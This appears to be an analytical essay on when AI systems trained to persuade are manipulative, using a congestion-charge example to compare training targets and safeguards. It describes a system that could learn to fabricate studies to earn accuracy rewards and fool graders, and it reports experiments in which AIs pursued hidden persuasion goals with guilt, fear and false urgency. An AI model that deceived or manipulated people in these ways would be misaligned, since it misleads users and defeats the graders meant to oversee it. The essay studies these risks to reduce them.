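Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2018) defines manipulation as hidden influence, the covert subversion of another person's power to decide. Their later paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), adds that manipulators target and exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions. On their account, an influence is hidden if people aren't conscious of it and couldn't easily discover it by asking themselves what was affecting their decision.

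If this is right, changing the target makes no direct difference. A system rewarded for accuracy could be manipulative if residents didn't know how it was influencing them. If they did know, even a system rewarded for attitude change could be acceptable. Disclosure is the natural remedy, but disclosing the target may not be enough. A resident who knows that developers trained the system to improve forecasts still doesn't know why it began with asthma figures. The developers may not know either, because the system learned its approach over thousands of practice conversations.

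Klenk objects that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In an example from the philosopher Barnhill, a father doesn't want his daughter to visit New York, so he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She may see what he is doing but still feel guilty and cancel the trip. Klenk also finds it odd that, if manipulation must be hidden, whether it occurred depends on how alert the victim was. A salesperson's appeal to a car buyer's pride would not be manipulation if the buyer saw through it. That requirement could encourage governments to educate potential victims instead of regulating the people who manipulate them.

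Susser and colleagues consider the loss of autonomy the deeper harm. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their work, argues that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

In *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026), Robert Noggle summarizes a theory that defines manipulation as an attempt to get someone to make a mistake, and he locates the wrong in that mistake. The mistake can be in what the person believes, wants or feels, or in acting against their own better judgment. The theory covers many of the tactics listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), such as exaggerating an option's advantages or making someone feel guilty for preferring another.

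On Noggle's account, the target matters a good deal. Training on attitude change rewards mistakes as readily as improvements, while rewards for accuracy and calibration penalize mistakes in the scored belief. But the system could still bring the resident to 70% through an exaggerated fear of asthma, which a forecast score wouldn't detect. It is also unclear whether a trained system attempts anything, but a developer can set that question aside and ask whether training rewards the system when people make mistakes.

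The three accounts differ most clearly on a system that openly says only true and relevant things, and says them because they proved effective in training. It hides nothing and induces no mistake, but it may still be manipulative on Klenk's account.

### A fabricated study that leads to the right answer

All three accounts condemn an ordinary lie, so a lie with a good result is a useful test of the targets. Suppose the system tells the resident about a made-up study of 12 cities in which congestion charges cut traffic by an average of 14%. The resident moves from 50% to 70%, which happens to be what the real evidence supports.

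With the correct answer set at 0.70, the invented study earns the maximum accuracy reward, 0.20, and the maximum expected Brier reward, 0.040. An honest summary that left the resident at 70% would earn the same amounts, because these rewards depend only on the listener's forecast. If the real evidence moved a skeptical resident only to 62%, while the invented study still moved them to 70%, the honest summary's expected Brier reward would fall to 0.034, and training would favor the invented study.

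A test of understanding might catch the lie, depending on what the system invents. If the invented study contains only one number, the resident can't explain why a charge would work less well in a city with poor public transport. But a system trained on this test could learn to invent a more instructive study, in which drivers switched to buses and traffic fell less where buses were scarce. The resident could then give good reasons, apply them to a new city and say what would lower the forecast. To catch this, graders would have to ask what evidence the resident relied on and look it up.

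Testing the belief against counterarguments can increase the reward for deception. The resident may respond to the weak reply about a cousin's city and the strong one about exempt taxis and vans just as someone who heard honest evidence would. But if the developer adds a strong reply revealing that the study doesn't exist, the resident loses the only reason for the change and returns to 50%. Retention is 0% after this reply, compared with 25% after the one about taxis, so the gap between weak and strong replies widens from 65 points to 90. A developer who rewarded that gap would therefore reward the system more for a belief that the resident abandons on learning the truth.

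Grading how far a reasonable listener should move doesn't solve this, because returning to 50% is reasonable. The developer needs a separate rule that correcting the system's own statements must leave the belief roughly unchanged. The correction must not include the real evidence, since that could bring the resident back to 70% and hide the problem.

Informed approval is different because people can object to the lie itself, even if it did them no harm. Residents who learn that the AI invented the study will probably call the method unacceptable, though some may forgive it because the forecast was right. But they can object only to what the disclosure includes, and it will include the fabrication only if someone has discovered it.

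In each case, someone has to check the system's claims to catch the lie. A developer who already does that check can make passing it a requirement, whatever target the system is trained on.

### The case that a better target is enough

Even if false claims are filtered out, training still selects among true ones by their effect. A defender of better targets can reply that this is harmless if the effect is the one good reasons produce. Klenk objects to influence when the aim of revealing reasons does not explain the means used. A message survives training because of the reward it earned. If the reward measures whether residents can give reasons, apply them and abandon them when they fail, then the message survived because it revealed reasons.

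Klenk's emphasis on function supports this reply. If optimizing a recommender for attention gives it the function of holding attention, optimizing a system for understanding should give it the function of producing understanding. Premise 3 would then be false for this target.

Klenk suggests that one way to check is to compare the method chosen with the one that would have been chosen to reveal reasons. A developer could ask a good teacher with no stake in the score to discuss the charge with similar residents. If the teacher and the system consistently presented the same evidence and admitted the same doubts, it would be hard to say what the system had disregarded.

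This defense is much weaker when the target is accuracy or calibration. Klenk discusses paternalistic "choice architects", who arrange options so that people choose well. They may care whether someone has reasons for an option but not whether their method reveals those reasons, so Klenk classes their influence as manipulative. A system rewarded for bringing the resident to 70% is in much the same position, because it has to find the belief that the evidence supports but doesn't have to show the resident the evidence.

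### The case that it is not enough

Klenk takes a harder case from the philosopher Gorin, in which a politician gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks this is the most effective way to win the election. The voters hear good reasons and may end up better informed, so nothing in her speeches would reveal a problem. Klenk still considers her manipulative, because she cares only whether her tactics work.

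A system trained for understanding avoids this comparison only if revealing reasons is the only way to raise its score. That condition failed in the tutoring experiments, where removing the gates led the tutor to give away far more solutions but hardly changed the simulated students' gains. So premise 3 is false for an ideal measure of understanding but true for any real measure on which residents can score well without grasping the reasons.

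Even with a perfect measure, people could still object that someone else chose the goal. The operator decides that the resident will learn about the congestion charge rather than, say, the city's neglected bus service. The resident may come to understand the charge very well while the operator benefits from having everyone think about it.

The resident may also never have agreed to be improved. Someone who asks when the last train leaves and receives a lesson on road pricing can reasonably object, even if the lesson is excellent. The objection is to paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good without their consent. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, notes that persuasion toward good ends, such as better learning or healthier behavior, may still use manipulative means, and that ethical problems remain if it bypasses reasoning or consent.

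Klenk adds that routine reliance on persuasive systems may erode people's capacity for independent judgment. A reward calculated one conversation at a time would not measure this, because the resident's assisted forecasts could all improve while the resident gradually lost the ability to forecast alone.

### Teaching, public health and consent

People already accept optimized influence in some settings. A teacher may try three explanations of fractions and keep the one that helps pupils most. A health department may test several antismoking messages and run the one that gets the most people to quit. If influence were always illegitimate when chosen for its effect, the teacher and the health department would both be doing something wrong.

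These examples are good evidence against that sweeping claim, but they support optimized persuasion to different degrees. An explanation of fractions usually works by showing pupils why the answer is right, so the most effective explanation is often the one that shows the reasons most clearly. People do criticize teachers when the most effective method doesn't show the reasons, as with a trick for passing the exam. A frightening picture of a diseased lung might get smokers to quit without telling them anything new. If the department chose the picture only for its effect on the quit rate, using it would count as manipulation under Klenk's account, though the lives saved might justify it.

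Teachers and health departments also work under constraints that a training reward does not provide. Parents can find out what a school teaches, and the school can fire a teacher who forges evidence. Voters can remove a government whose health campaigns they dislike. A private company that promotes a congestion charge through a chatbot may face no similar constraints.

Consent can answer part of the objection. El-Sayed and colleagues observe that people seek out persuasion in areas such as educational coaching and weight management. The resident could similarly ask the AI for help making a better forecast, or for the best case against their current view. The resident could then no longer complain that the operator had imposed the aim, because they would have chosen it themselves.

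But agreeing to an aim doesn't mean agreeing to every method. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits but also shames the client's body. The shaming is manipulative even though the client wanted encouragement to exercise. Developers should ask people which methods they permit, as well as which topic and aim, and let them change their minds later. As with later approval, the persuader shouldn't do the asking.

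### Measuring methods and results separately

Akbulut and colleagues measured process and outcome separately in the same conversations. For process, they measured the share of an AI's messages that contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. For outcomes, they recorded whether people strengthened or reversed their beliefs, and whether they would take actions such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. They compared people who had talked to an AI with people who had read cards arguing for one side.

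Two versions of the AI each had a hidden goal. The researchers instructed one to use manipulative cues in pursuit of its goal. They gave the other no such instructions and told it not to deceive people. They counted cues only in the public policy conversations, where 30.3% of the first version's messages contained a cue, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Both versions had more effect than the cards on three of the four outcomes. The two versions did not differ significantly in effect, despite the difference in cues.

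The versions did differ on some outcomes in other domains. The AI told to use cues strengthened more people's beliefs about investments than the other version, and reversed more people's beliefs about health supplements. In the policy conversations, appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief, while maligning another group and making people doubt their environment were associated with more. These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the differences. For example, the AI may have appealed to guilt when its other arguments were already failing.

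A low cue count therefore doesn't mean the AI had little influence. The eight cues also don't include fabrication, so counting them would miss the invented traffic study. A false claim that most neighbors support the charge could count as social pressure, which is on the list.

### Limits on permitted means

El-Sayed and colleagues propose aiming safeguards at the psychological mechanisms through which an AI persuades. One reason is that people agree more about harmful methods than about harmful results. Encouraging someone to count calories, for instance, may help one person and harm another who is already underweight. They rank six mechanisms by how likely each is to harm people's reasoning. The examples about the congestion charge are illustrative:

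| Risk | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Deception and lack of transparency | Inventing a traffic study |
| Higher | Manipulative strategies | Warning that the neighbors will disapprove of anyone who doubts the charge |
| Intermediate | Anthropomorphism (seeming human) | Claiming to worry about its own children's lungs |
| Intermediate | Trust and rapport | Flattering the resident's grasp of economics |
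| Intermediate | Altering the choice environment | Mentioning only the cities where traffic fell |
| Lower | Personalization | Discussing bus routes with someone who takes the bus |

The researchers say the order is approximate and meant to help developers decide which safeguards to build first. Personalization ranks low because good argument includes choosing reasons that are relevant to the person, but personalization can also make the higher-ranked mechanisms more effective.

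One proposal is to train classifiers to recognize particular mechanisms of persuasion in text, then use them as reward models so that a system learns to avoid those mechanisms. Jigsaw, a Google company, has built classifiers for fearmongering, scapegoating and alienation. Human raters may be less dependable, because many manipulative methods work without people noticing them, and raters may score flattery favorably.

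A classifier still needs access to the facts, because it can't detect an invented study from a message's text alone. A developer who bans only the higher-risk mechanisms would still allow paltering, since selective presentation ranks as intermediate risk. Premise 3 would hold even if the developer banned all of these mechanisms, because training would still choose among the permitted messages by their effect. Gorin's politician, for example, could obey a rule against lying and still pick whichever truths won the most votes.

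### Removing credit for influence through a chosen route

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, change what a system receives credit for. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate influence, and give a person's political beliefs as a possible example. They remove the system's incentive to influence those beliefs rather than trying to write a reward for the right ones.

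In their simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push that person into the river. An agent trained in the ordinary way pushes them. The path-specific calculation scores each action as if the person had stayed on the path, so pushing them earns nothing and the agent takes the long way.

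For a persuasive AI, the calculation would be

credited reward = R(message, Z₀),

where *R* is the ordinary reward and Z₀ is the delicate state as it would have been after some default message, such as a neutral fact sheet. Suppose the delicate state is the resident's fear of the neighbors' disapproval. One message moves the resident 8 points with thin evidence and another 12 by stirring up this fear. A second message moves the resident 14 points with fuller evidence and no pressure:

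| Message | Actual forecast | Expected Brier reward | Forecast with fear at its default level | Path-specific reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin evidence and pressure | 70% | 0.040 | 58% | 0.026 |
| Fuller evidence | 64% | 0.036 | 64% | 0.036 |

The ordinary reward favors pressure because pressure brings the resident to the right forecast, while the path-specific reward favors the evidence. If a developer could remove credit for every route except the resident's grasp of genuine reasons, a message could earn reward only by revealing such reasons, which would come closer to answering Klenk's objection than a list of banned methods does. A developer training for later approval could also calculate that approval as if the resident's support for the charge had stayed the same, so that the system gained nothing by turning people into grateful supporters.

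This is difficult to do with people. Nobody can observe what a frightened resident would have believed without the fear. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments alone can't identify these quantities for effects over more than one step, so developers need a simulation or further assumptions. The example above assumes that the effects of fear and evidence add up, but fear may change how someone reads the evidence. The developer also can't remove credit for changes in the forecast itself, because every message would then earn the same reward.

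Removing credit is also weaker than imposing a penalty. In the ice cream example, if the person falls into the river by accident, the agent uses the short path. A persuasive AI trained this way would have no incentive to frighten the resident, but it could still learn to exploit a fear the resident already had.

Side effects can also remain. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on simulated recommendation systems, treating users' preferences as delicate. The method slowed preference drift compared with ordinary training, with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences. The method makes a system safe only if unintended influence is unlikely to do harm.

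### A verdict on each target

These verdicts apply to each target by itself, before a developer adds a gate, limits the permitted methods or asks for consent:

| Target | If the wrong is hidden influence | If the wrong is inducing mistakes | If the wrong is indifference to revealing reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief accuracy | Fails, because the resident may not know what moved them | Helps with the scored belief but misses false beliefs that led to it | Fails, because a correct belief earns full reward without reasons |
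| Calibration | Fails for the same reason | Helps, and also discourages false certainty | Fails, because the resident can copy the number |
| Understanding | Helps only a little, since people can know the reasons without knowing how the system influenced them | Helps a good deal if graders check the sources | Comes closest, as far as the test requires a real grasp of the reasons |
| Response to counterargument | Helps only if a reply exposes the method | Helps with beliefs that resist good evidence, but can reward a fabrication that collapses when exposed | Helps, though residents may respond to reasons that the system never gave them |
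| Reflective endorsement | Comes closest, because hidden methods can cost approval once people learn of them | Helps with mistakes that the disclosure identifies | Fails, because people may approve of charm or flattery |

Understanding and reflective endorsement do best under different accounts, so a developer unsure which account is right has reason to use both, along with a gate against false claims. None of the five targets secures the resident's agreement to the conversation or its aim. A better target can make optimized persuasion less manipulative, but the persuasion still needs consent or some other justification to be legitimate.
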